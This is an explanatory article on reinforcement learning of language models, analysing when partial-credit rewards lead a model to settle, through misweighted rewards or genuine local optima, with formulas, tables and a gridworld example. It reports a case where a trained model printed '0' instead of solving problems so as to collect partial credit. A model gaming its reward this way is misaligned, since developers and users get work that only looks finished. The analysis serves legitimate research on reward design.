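# Misweighted partial credit and genuine local optima in reinforcement learning of language models

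## Two reasons a model settles for partial credit

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behavior and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned from text, mostly on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and programming. Many of these tasks are so hard that the model almost never fully solves them at first. Developers therefore often reward partial solutions with partial credit. The model may then keep producing outputs that reliably earn partial credit and stop attempting full solutions.

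A model can settle for partial credit for two reasons. With *misweighted partial credit*, the reward for partial solutions is so high that settling earns more than trying for a full solution, even for a model that is as good at the task as training can make it. Better exploration doesn't help, because settling still earns the most reward however widely the model searches. In a *genuine local optimum*, full solutions would earn more under the same reward, and the model could learn to produce them, but training never gets it there. Since the reward already favors full solutions, the problem is how training searches for them.

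### One coding problem with ten tests

A case study in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how partial credit arises. The program receives a grid of whole numbers and must return a grid of the same size, in which each entry is the remainder when the product of all the *other* entries is divided by 12345. The easy program multiplies everything into one enormous integer and divides that integer by each entry in turn. This works on small grids but runs out of time on large ones, and in the case study it passed 84% of the tests. An efficient program avoids the enormous integer by building up products from the front and the back of the grid and keeping only remainders along the way, but it is easier to get wrong.

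Suppose, for round numbers, that the problem comes with ten tests and that the easy program passes eight of them.

The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. For this prompt, it might write the easy program most of the time and try the efficient one occasionally. A *rollout* is one output sampled from the policy during training or, for an agent that edits files and runs commands, one whole run. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action and the text so far as the state. But the reward usually arrives only once the text is complete, so it is common to treat the full output as a single action, as *REAL* (2026) notes. Questions about partial credit rarely need a more detailed view.

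The *reward* is the number the grader assigns to a rollout. A *binary reward* is 1 if all ten tests pass and 0 otherwise. A *pass-rate reward* is the fraction of tests that pass. The correct efficient program earns 1 under both. The easy program earns 0 under the binary reward and 0.8 under the pass-rate reward. An efficient program with an indexing mistake might pass only two tests, earning 0 under the binary reward and 0.2 under the pass-rate reward.

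Training aims at the policy with the highest expected reward, and the usual family of methods for language models is *policy gradient*. The training system samples several rollouts for a prompt, scores them, and subtracts a baseline, for instance their mean, to get each rollout's *advantage*. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose six of eight rollouts contain the easy program and two contain the faulty efficient one. Under the pass-rate reward, the mean is (6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2)/8 = 0.65. The easy program has an advantage of 0.15 and the faulty efficient program has one of −0.45, so the update pushes the model away from the approach that could have passed all ten tests. Under the binary reward, all eight rollouts score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model does not change.

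That last possibility is the main reason for giving partial credit. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate how often it happens with eight rollouts per task. If each rollout has a 10% chance of solving the task, all eight get the same binary reward in 43% of groups; at 5% the figure is 66%. Their own reward is the fraction of requested checks that the agent's work passes (3 out of 12 gives 0.25), or zero if the agent breaks anything that worked before. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model, on 1,700 tasks with this reward, and its rate of full solutions rose on all six outside benchmarks they tried, so partial credit does not always lead a model to settle for partial solutions. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the team behind the coding model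 DeepCoder avoided partial credit and rewarded only code that passed every sampled test, partly to keep the model from optimizing for simple edge cases without solving the core problem.

### Why the outputs look the same in both cases

In the ten-test example, settling on the easy program earns s = 0.8 every time. If an *attempt* at the efficient program currently succeeds one time in ten, and a failed attempt earns a *fallback credit* of b = 0.2 on average, then an attempt is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. This is far less than 0.8, so training moves the model toward the easy program.

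Whether this is a mistake depends on the *attainable success probability*, which is how often attempts would succeed if the model got proper practice at them. Nobody has observed this number yet. If practice would bring it to 90%, an attempt would be worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, compared with 0.8 for the easy program. The reward then favors full solutions, and a model that keeps writing the easy program is in a genuine local optimum. If practice would bring it only to 60%, an attempt would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The easy program then has the highest expected reward of any policy within the model's reach, and the partial credit is misweighted. The two strategies have the same expected reward at 75%, the break-even probability (s − b)/(1 − b). The rollouts look the same in both cases, with mostly easy programs scoring 0.8 and an occasional failed attempt at an efficient one.

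Even outputs that look like blatant cheating don't show why a model settled for partial credit. *Agnostics* (2025), a paper on training models to write less common programming languages, describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve competition problems in Lua. A program that passed all tests earned 1, and a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2. During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full reward. The model's output often introduced a "draft" and then gave a program that ignored the problem and, for instance, just printed "0". On held-out problems from the same source, two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6%, against 24.8% for the model trained without partial credit. The paper concludes that the models had learned to abuse the partial credit.

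This describes the behavior fairly but is incomplete as a diagnosis, because printing "0" is compatible with both a genuine local optimum and a misweighted reward. Going by the published scores, the two partial-credit models averaged 0.31 and 0.32 under the reward that trained them, if all their unsuccessful programs ran without errors. The comparison model would average between 0.25 and 0.40 under the same reward, depending on how many of its own failed programs ran without errors. If its average is near 0.40, the partial-credit models settled into a policy that earned less than one they could evidently have reached, which indicates a genuine local optimum. If it is near 0.25, they had found the policy that earned more, and the reward was at fault.

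### A gridworld with both cases

In a small enough environment, one can calculate the best policy exactly and compare it with what the agent does. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) does this with a classroom program in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid, starting in the top left corner. The goal is in the bottom right corner, eight steps away, and gives a reward of 10. Two pits are each four steps from the start. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the episode, and each step that doesn't end it gives a reward of −0.1. A pit normally gives −10, but students can change that number. If they make it positive, the pit works like partial credit because it is easy to reach, gives some reward, and ends the episode.

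The agent also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a reward that arrives after one further step counts 0.95 times as much, after two further steps 0.95² times, and so on. On the way to the goal the first seven steps cost 0.1 each and the eighth brings the 10. Seen from the start, this path is worth

$$V_{\text{goal}} = -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^{6}) + 0.95^{7} \times 10 = -0.603 + 6.983 = 6.380.$$

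On the way to a pit that pays R, three steps cost 0.1 each and the fourth brings R:

$$V_{\text{pit}} = -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^{2}) + 0.95^{3} \times R = -0.285 + 0.857\,R.$$

The two are equal at R = 7.774. Jueng found the same threshold numerically by computing the optimal policy for different pit rewards. The optimal policy walks to the goal below this threshold and into a pit above it.

Jueng then trained the agent with *tabular Q-learning*. The agent keeps a table that lists, for each cell and move, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows. After every step, it adjusts the estimate for the move it just made toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next move. In these runs, it picked a random move 30% of the time and otherwise the move with the highest estimate.

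With a pit reward of 20, the pit path is worth 16.86 and the goal path is still worth 6.38. The trained agent went into a pit in all ten runs, each with a different random seed. This is the right choice under this reward, so the problem is the reward rather than the agent's optimization.

With a pit reward of 5, the pit path is worth about 4.0, so reaching the goal is still much better. The trained agent again ended in a pit in all ten runs, because it had hardly any chance to learn about the goal. Jueng reports that 100% of *training* episodes also ended in a pit. The pits are close to the start, so the agent stumbles into one early, and the values in its table then lead it back there. Each fall ends the episode before the agent can reach the goal, so the goal's reward of 10 has little chance of entering the table. This learning method can find the goal, since the same kind of agent reliably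 learned the eight-step path when a pit carried the original penalty of 10. Rewarding the pit gave the agent too little experience of the goal, even though reaching it was still the best policy.

Jueng summarizes the pair as "Behaviorally identical, diagnostically opposite". Jueng built the environment and could see every entry of the table, but admits to having at first misread the behavior of the agent with the pit reward of 5. It looked like *reward hacking*, meaning that the agent exploited a badly written reward, and only the comparison with the computed optimum corrected this.

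It would be a stretch to infer from this small teaching example how often either problem occurs in language models. The grid has 25 cells, the only randomness is the agent's own, and a table of 100 numbers holds everything the agent has learned. Policy-gradient training of a language model adjusts probabilities directly instead of keeping such a table. It also stalls differently, when mediocre but likely outputs draw probability away from better ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified setting. The better option is also less attractive for a different reason. In the grid, it is farther away, so discounting reduces its value more. Without discounting, the goal path would be worth 9.3 and the pit path R − 0.3, and the threshold would rise from 7.774 to 9.6. Language-model training commonly applies no discount, according to Yang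 and colleagues, and there the better option is less attractive mainly because the model may fail to achieve it.

### Wrong weights and wrong optima

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) compares the reward a designer cares about with the proxy the designer writes down, and calls a proxy "misweighted" if it includes the right goals in the wrong proportions. In its traffic example, the true objective combines short commutes with gentle acceleration (to limit emissions), and a proxy that gives acceleration too little weight is misweighted. The paper distinguishes this from a proxy that substitutes a different measure, such as average speed for commute time, and from one that measures the right thing in too small an area, such as highways only. Partial credit for code fits the description of misweighting well, because passing some tests and passing all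 of them both matter, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each.

Wrong proportions do not automatically produce wrong behavior. Pan and colleagues built four misweighted proxies, and by their count only one of them, which penalized lane changes too lightly, made the agent do worse on the true objective. The true count may be higher, because in an Atari game that they list as harmless, longer training on the proxy eventually lowered the true reward. In the gridworld, a reward of 5 for a pit is too high if the agent is meant to reach the goal, but walking to the goal is still the best policy. *Misweighted partial credit* is therefore a narrower term than Pan and colleagues' misweighting. It requires the credit to be high enough that settling for it earns the highest expected reward, even at the success probability that the model could attain.

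The idea that an agent can fail under a good reward is older still. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a "reward-result gap" between the reward an agent receives and the one it appears to optimize, and lists sparse rewards, training that stalls early and too little exploration among the causes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends diagnosing exploration failures before changing the algorithm, for example by checking whether a scripted expert can solve the task.

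Jueng could make this diagnosis in the gridworld because calculating the best policy exactly takes almost no time there. Nobody can list all the programs a language model might write, so the same diagnosis has to rest on estimates of what partial solutions earn and how often attempts succeed now or could succeed after more training. We need those estimates to determine which policy is best under the reward as written and whether training can reach it.

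## Calculating whether settling or attempting pays more

The break-even probability comes from comparing two expected rewards. Settling earns s, and an attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p + (1 − p)b on average. The attempt's advantage over settling is

$$p + (1-p)\,b - s = (1-b)\,(p - p^*), \qquad p^* = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

Since b is below 1, attempting has the higher expected reward exactly when p is above p*. The formula also gives the size of the difference. With b = 0.2, the expected reward from attempting exceeds that from settling by 0.08 for every ten percentage points that p is above p*.

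A policy can also attempt a full solution in some rollouts and settle for partial credit in the rest. Its expected reward is then a weighted average of the two payoffs, so no mixture beats always choosing the better option.

### What moves the break-even probability

The table gives p* for several values of s and b.

| Settling pays | b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | below 0 (attempting always pays more) |
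| s = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| s = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| s = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.833 |

At a success probability of 30%, for instance, an attempt has an expected reward of 0.30 without fallback credit, 0.44 with b = 0.2 and 0.58 with b = 0.4. If the reward for settling is 0.5, attempting is better only at b = 0.4.

Lowering s and raising b both make attempts more attractive, but b matters much less when settling earns nearly the full reward. Raising b from 0 to 0.4 cuts the break-even probability from 0.5 to 0.167 when s = 0.5, but only from 0.9 to 0.833 when s = 0.9. Pass-rate rewards can easily make s this high. In the case study by Li and colleagues, the easy program passed 84% of the tests, so if failed attempts earned nothing, attempts would have to succeed at least 84% of the time to match settling. If the easy program failed only one of a hundred tests, the figure would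 be 99%.

When b equals s, the break-even probability is 0. An agent can make them equal by writing the easy program, saving it, and submitting the saved copy if its attempt at the efficient program fails. The attempt then risks only time. A model that must give one program in a single answer has no such fallback, so the same partial credit can be misweighted for this model and harmless for the agent.

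### Success now and success after training

The current success probability, p0, determines whether training now makes attempts more or less common. The best policy depends on the highest attainable success probability, p_max. The next table uses s = 0.5 and b = 0.2, which give p* = 0.375.

| p0 | p_max | Attempt pays now | Attempt could pay | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.44 | The credit is misweighted |
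| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.84 | Settling is a trap |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.84 | Attempts already pay but may be too rare |

If practice can raise the success probability from 5% to 80%, a model that settles can miss a better policy. Attempts would eventually be worth 0.84, but today they are worth 0.24, which is less than settling. Training therefore makes attempts rarer on average, and the model gets less of the practice it needs to improve. Some runs might still leave the settled policy, because the update reinforces the individual attempts that succeed, which might raise the success probability above the break-even point of 0.375 before the model stops attempting. If training doesn't leave the settled policy, that policy is a genuine local optimum.

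If attempts already succeed half the time, the average attempt earns more than settling, so training makes attempts more likely, but it may do so very slowly. In the simplest version of the setting that Shang and colleagues analyze, a model's score for an output (its *logit*, which the model converts into a probability) grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. If all attempts are treated as one such output and make up 1% of rollouts, the average reward is 0.501, the advantage of attempting is 0.099, and the logit grows at a rate of about 0.001. If attempts made up half of all rollouts, the advantage would be 0.05, but the rate would be 0.025, about 25 times as high.

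This case is easy to overlook because p0 is the share of *attempts* that succeed, not the share of all rollouts. A model that attempts a full solution in 1% of its rollouts and succeeds in half of those attempts has a p0 of 50%, but it fully solves the problem in only 0.5% of rollouts. Someone who saw only the 0.5% would conclude that attempts almost never succeed.

The answer can also differ from problem to problem. In the *Agnostics* experiment, settling by printing "0" earned a reward of 0.2. Suppose that half of all failed attempts run without an error, so that b = 0.1. The break-even probability is then 0.11, below the 24.8% success rate of the model trained without partial credit. But if the model succeeds on one problem 60% of the time and on another 5% of the time, an attempt earns an average of 0.64 on the easier problem and 0.145 on the harder one. The best policy would attempt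 the easier problem and print "0" on the harder one. The credit would be misweighted only for problems like the harder one, assuming practice can't help much with them.

### Why ranking full solutions first is not enough

Partial credit can make settling pay more than attempting even when every full solution earns more than every partial one. Researchers often judge rewards by roughly this kind of ordering. According to Shang and colleagues, the primary metric for reward models (networks trained to predict human preferences) is *ranking accuracy*, the share of examples in which the better output scores higher than all the worse ones. A reward with s = 0.99 and a reward with s = 0.01 both have perfect ranking accuracy on examples that compare full solutions with partial ones, but with b = 0, their break-even probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

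Ranking accuracy measures how well a reward orders finished outputs, but training compares policies by their average reward. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents on long computing tasks, makes this point about its own reward. Every successful run earns more than every failed one, but the reward can still favor a policy whose success rate is almost 20 percentage points lower than another's. This requires the less successful policy's failed runs to come close to finishing the task and the other policy's failed runs to achieve almost nothing.

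Ranking is enough if the model can learn to produce full solutions with certainty, because an attempt is then worth 1, which is more than any s below 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the general rule that, if only expected reward counts, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several outputs if they tie. An output with a reward of 0.99 therefore gets no probability if another has a reward of 1.

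For a single problem with a reliable grader, some text earns 1, and some possible policy always writes that text, so partial credit below 1 can't be misweighted on its own. Misweighting requires a further cause, such as attempts that stay risky however long the model trains, credit that adds up to more than 1, or a penalty for length, time, or moving away from a reference model.

### Attempts that stay risky

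The most common cause is probably that the model cannot become good enough. It has a limited number of parameters and has to solve many different problems, including new ones, so it can't memorize a correct answer to each. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this case formally. In its setting, an ideal policy with a success rate of 1 exists, but the model can't represent it, so training can only select among policies that sometimes fail.

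Limits on the length of a run have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues show eight runs by a trained model on one task, repairing and loading a data warehouse within about 65,000 tokens. Five runs ran out of tokens, two submitted incomplete work, and one finished the warehouse but never submitted it. A better model might fit the work into the limit, but if it can't, the limit itself keeps p_max low.

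The break-even formula can be turned around to find the highest credit that is safe for a given p_max. Settling must pay less than an attempt at its best, so

$$s < p_{\max} + (1 - p_{\max})\,b.$$

With b = 0.2, the bound is 0.92 if attempts can reach 90% success, 0.6 if they can reach 50%, and 0.44 if they can reach only 30%. So a reward that works well for a strong model may be misweighted for a weaker one trained on the same problems.

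All of this assumes that settling can't yield more reward than a full solution. If a model can collect the same partial credit repeatedly, s can exceed 1, and settling then yields more reward than attempting a full solution, even when success is certain.

### Costs for length and time

Full solutions often take longer, and many reward functions penalize the extra time. In the gridworld, such penalties made the pit's smaller reward competitive with the goal's, even though the agent could reach the goal every time.

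For a language model, suppose that the developers subtract c from the reward for every thousand tokens. Settling takes 2,000 tokens and an attempt takes 12,000, whether it succeeds or not. The attempt then costs 10c more than settling, and the break-even probability becomes

$$p^* = \frac{s - b + 10c}{1-b}.$$

Take s = 0.5 and b = 0.2 again. Without the penalty, p* is 0.375. It rises to 0.5 at c = 0.01 and to 0.75 at c = 0.03, so in this example a penalty of 0.03 per thousand tokens, which is small next to a reward of 1, doubles the success rate that attempts need. At c = 0.05, p* reaches 1. A full solution that is certain to succeed is then worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 after the penalty, the same as settling, which is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With any higher penalty, settling gives more reward even for a model that never fails.

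The break-even probability also depends on which responses are penalized. If the developers penalize only successful full solutions for length, at the same c = 0.03, a full solution earns 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 and everything else keeps its original reward. The break-even probability is then (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.64 − 0.2) = 0.68. This is a little lower than 0.75 because failed attempts are no longer penalized, although removing the penalty on settling partly offsets this.

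### How a KL penalty changes the best policy

A *KL penalty* charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Developers use it to prevent the model from drifting into odd language, exploiting flaws in the reward, or forgetting what it could do before. The penalized objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

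Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, r(y) is the reward for output y, and β is the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the policy and the reference model have identical output distributions, and it grows as the policy favors outputs the reference model would rarely write.

Korbak and colleagues give the policy that maximizes this objective:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

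where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) writes it out. With this π*, the objective can be rewritten as −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z. No choice of policy affects β log Z, and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to make it zero by setting π = π*. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to papers on control theory by Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005), and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

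Korbak and colleagues point out that this separates two ways to fail. A developer can define the wrong target distribution, or training can fail to get close enough to the right one. The first corresponds to misweighted partial credit and the second to a genuine local optimum.

To find out how often the best policy settles, divide the formula for full solutions by the formula for partial solutions that earn s. The constant Z cancels:

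$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{full})}{\pi^*(\text{partial})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{full})}{\pi_0(\text{partial})}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{1-s}{\beta}\right).$$

The optimal odds of full to partial solutions are the reference model's odds times a factor that depends on the reward gap and the penalty. The result holds for all full solutions taken together, since the formula multiplies outputs with equal reward by the same factor. Suppose that the reference model writes one full solution for every 10,000 partial ones:

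| Settling pays | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.04 | β at which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 2.2 | 7.2 million | 0.109 |
| s = 0.2 | 0.30 | 49,000 | 0.087 |
| s = 0.5 | 0.015 | 27 | 0.054 |
| s = 0.8 | 0.0007 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

With s = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the best policy writes about 67 partial solutions for every full one. Even a model that could write the efficient program flawlessly would maximize the penalized objective by settling for partial solutions most of the time, so the result doesn't depend on exploration or on the risk of a failed attempt. With the same s but β = 0.04, the best policy writes 27 full solutions for every partial one.

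Cutting the credit s to 0.2 while keeping β at 0.1 improves the odds of a full solution over a partial one twentyfold, but partial solutions still outnumber full ones by more than three to one. Even with no credit, partial solutions make up almost a third of the two kinds of output at this β. The penalty then accounts for much of the settling, and the developers would have to lower β as well as s.

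If the reference model writes full solutions with probability 0.0001 and partial ones nearly always, a policy that writes only full solutions incurs a penalty of β × ln(10,000), or 9.2β. At β = 0.1, the reward after the penalty is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, far less than the 0.5 from settling. At β = 0.04, it is 0.63. Each further tenfold drop in the probability of a full solution adds 2.3β to the penalty. For a problem that the reference model solves once in a hundred million outputs, settling at s = 0.5 is therefore the better choice once β exceeds 0.027. Such small probabilities are realistic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero, but that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small.

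No value of β helps if the partial solution earns the full reward, for example because the tests are too weak to catch the slow program. Then s = 1, the exponential factor is 1, and the odds stay at one in 10,000. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) study how the best policy depends on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of rewards relative to reference probabilities. They focus on diversity and find that the optimum tends to concentrate on a single kind of output in common settings, including when outputs have equal rewards.

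### Combining the penalty with risky attempts

The closed form treats every output as separately adjustable, as if training could make successful attempts more likely without also making failed ones more likely. Real models often can't separate the two, because they don't know beforehand which attempts will work. It is then better to compare policies that the model can actually reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* derives the comparison for binary rewards, and it carries over to partial credit by subtracting one policy's objective from the other's. The attempting policy is better if

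$$\text{extra expected reward} > \beta \times \text{extra KL divergence}.$$

Suppose an attempting policy averages a reward of 0.7 at a divergence of 6 from the reference model, while a settling policy averages 0.5 at a divergence of 0.5. Attempting adds 0.2 in reward and 5.5 in divergence, so it is better only if the penalty coefficient β is below 0.2/5.5, or about 0.036.

Under the plain reward, the best policy always attempts or always settles, but with a KL penalty it is a mixture of the two, in proportions that depend on β. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of training with an unreliable grader. Without the penalty, the share of bad outputs goes to 0 or 1. With any positive β it stops in between, although it can get arbitrarily close to 1 when β is tiny. A stable mixture of full and partial solutions therefore doesn't show that training is unfinished.

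Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which weakens the penalty over time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds, each trained to its optimum, lead to the same policy as a single round with β/k. In the example with s = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the odds are 0.015 after one round. Each further round multiplies them by 148, giving 2.2 after the second and about 330 after the third. Partial credit that makes settling optimal in the first round may therefore not make it optimal over the whole run. In practice, the equivalence is only approximate. In the paper's experiments, it held for the learned reward used in training, but resets produced a significantly higher true reward than a lower β did.

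### Whether current training runs use a KL penalty

Methods differ in whether they include the penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call it ubiquitous in reinforcement learning of language models, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says that most practical methods include one. Shang and colleagues describe it as optional. Hu and colleagues trained their agents without it (β = 0) and only limited how far a policy update could move the model. Such a limit slows training but doesn't change which policy is best.

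Where developers do use a penalty, its effect depends on its strength. Shah and colleagues tested values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 on mathematics problems with a binary reward. In the example with s = 0.5 and reference odds of one in 10,000, settling would be the best policy at all of these values except 0.05. The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a low strength, and the paper counts low strengths among the common settings. At 0.001, the penalty subtracts only 0.009 from the reward for a one-in-10,000 solution, so partial credit would have to exceed about 0.99 before the penalty made settling optimal. When the penalty is this weak, settling almost certainly has another cause.

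Lowering β to stop a model from settling may also make its full solutions less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* predicts that if the model can't represent the ideal policy, a small β pushes it toward fewer and fewer distinct correct outputs. Raising β doesn't reliably fix this, since *ARMOR* (2026) found that the usual penalty wasn't enough to keep training both stable and improving.

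How the training code applies the penalty also matters, because the β in the settings file may not have the effect the closed form predicts. Calculating the exact divergence requires too much computation, so training programs estimate it from rollouts. Shah and colleagues found that the simplest estimate, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, gives the correct gradient if the rollouts come from the current policy and the program subtracts the estimate from the reward. If the program instead adds the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, its average effect on the gradient is zero. In theory the run then behaves as if β were 0, although some of these runs became unstable in their experiments.

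*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a popular method that compares several rollouts for the same prompt, puts a different estimate into the loss. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is biased and that training therefore doesn't optimize the intended objective. The bias can change the verdict. If the whole output counts as one action, their gradient formula is the one for KL(π₀‖π), with the two distributions swapped. This version mainly penalizes the policy for abandoning outputs that the reference model writes often. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the best policy then satisfies

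$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant Λ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. With reference odds of one in 10,000, s = 0.5 and β = 0.1, Λ is barely above 1. Partial solutions get a probability of about 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and full solutions get the remaining 0.8. Under the intended penalty, full solutions would get about 1.5%. The same credit and the same β thus make settling optimal under the intended penalty, but not under this simplified version of GRPO's.

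## Why training can stall although full solutions pay more

Policy-gradient training changes common outputs faster than rare ones. In the simplest setting that Shang and colleagues analyze, an output's logit changes by its probability times its advantage. The logit of a partial solution that the model writes often can therefore rise faster than that of a full solution that has a much higher reward but hardly ever appears.

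### Common outputs outgrow rare ones

Suppose a model writes a certain partial solution with probability 0.2 and a full solution with probability 0.001. The partial solution earns 0.5 and all other outputs earn nothing, so the average reward is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.101. The two logits then grow at these rates:

$$\text{partial: } 0.2 \times (0.5 - 0.101) = 0.0798, \qquad \text{full: } 0.001 \times (1 - 0.101) = 0.0009.$$

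The full solution has more than twice the advantage, but the partial solution's logit grows about 90 times as fast.

A growing logit doesn't guarantee a growing probability, because all the probabilities have to sum to 1. In this setting, the probability of an output y changes at the relative rate

$$\frac{1}{\pi(y)}\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)A(y) - \sum_z \pi(z)^2 A(z),$$

where A is the advantage and the sum runs over all outputs. If a great many other outputs share the remaining 79.9%, each of them too rare to matter, the sum is about 0.016. The full solution's own push of 0.0009 is much smaller, so its probability shrinks by about 1.5% per unit of time while the partial solution's grows by 6.4%. Without partial credit, the full solution's probability would grow by about 0.1% per unit of time. Here the credit turns slow growth into a faster decline.

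Shang and colleagues point out that outputs generally don't gain probability if they earn less than the model's current average reward. A model that averages 0.6 is therefore unlikely to shift toward partial solutions that earn 0.5. They also prove that changing the reward for outputs the model almost never writes barely affects a training run of a given length. The concern is therefore credit for partial solutions that the model already writes often.

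Once the model writes the partial solution almost every time, its average reward is close to 0.5 and the partial solution's advantage is close to zero. The sign of this advantage depends on the few remaining outputs, because full solutions raise the average and failures lower it. As long as failures have the larger effect, the average stays below 0.5 and training keeps reinforcing the partial solution.

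Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this *self-trapping* and illustrate it with three outputs that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy almost always produces the mediocre output, worth 0.9, the best output's logit grows faster than the mediocre one's only if the best output is at least four times as likely as the worst. In their example, training starts with probabilities of 1% for the best output, 5% for the mediocre one and 94% for the worst. The mediocre output's logit initially grows 4.4 times as fast as the best one's, and plain policy gradient needs more than 7,000 updates to escape the trap.

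Mei and Osband's modified update supports the explanation that failures keep the policy trapped. The update reduces the contribution of outputs with a negative advantage, especially rare ones, and the policy then escapes much faster from the same starting point. The theory covers policies with a separate parameter for each output. Mei and Osband also construct a case with shared parameters in which their update gets stuck at a suboptimal policy. In an image-classification test with a small neural network, however, it still recovered from bad starting points faster than the plain method.

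Researchers knew about the trap before they studied partial credit for language models. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trace it to a 2020 paper by Jincheng Mei and others, which named it the "gravity well". They show that it cannot occur if the best action gains at least as much probability as any other action at every update. Softmax policy gradient can violate this condition and even make the best action less likely. The 2020 paper proposed making probabilities proportional to a power of the scores, usually the square, instead of their exponential. This weakens the gravity well without removing it.

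Laroche and Tachet des Combes also find that policy gradient is slow to unlearn. In a test with two actions, they apply n updates that favor one action and then swap the rewards. Policy gradient needs at least n further updates to get back to where it started. Developers who lower the partial credit after a model has settled may therefore have to wait a long time to see an effect.

### How long the delay can last

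Shang and colleagues prove that partial credit can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. They compare two runs that start from the same policy. In one run, a mediocre output earns its partial credit; in the other, it earns as little as the worst outputs. The theorem assumes the following:

- There is one best output and one mediocre output with a positive reward. All other outputs earn the same reward, which is zero or less.
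- Outputs have nothing in common, so making one more likely doesn't directly raise or lower another's logit.
- The best output starts out very rare, and the bad outputs have a small share within a fixed range.
- Training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps on a single prompt.

These starting conditions are strict. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the best output's initial probability must be below about eight in a million, and the bad outputs' combined probability must be between 2.5% and 5%. The mediocre output therefore starts with a probability of about 95% or more.

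The proof follows the mechanism described above. The mediocre output's logit grows so much faster than the best output's that the best output loses probability, and it keeps losing probability until the policy is almost entirely on the mediocre output. There the gradient nearly vanishes, because a policy that almost always writes the same thing has almost nothing to compare. Escaping then takes a long time. Without partial credit, probability moves directly to the best output. If the best output starts with probability π₀, the times needed to come close to the maximum reward satisfy

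$$t_{\text{credit}} \ge C_1\,\pi_0^{-14/13}, \qquad t_{\text{no credit}} \le C_2\,\pi_0^{-1},$$

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the rewards and on how close is close enough. As π₀ shrinks, the difference between the two times grows without limit.

However, the exponents of the two bounds differ by only 1/13, so making π₀ ten trillion times smaller increases their ratio only tenfold. For rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a target average of 0.9, the formulas give C₁ ≈ 0.002 and C₂ ≈ 400, so the theorem guarantees a delay only if π₀ is below roughly 10⁻⁶⁹. The theorem shows that the delay has no upper limit, but it has little bearing on outputs that a training run might sample.

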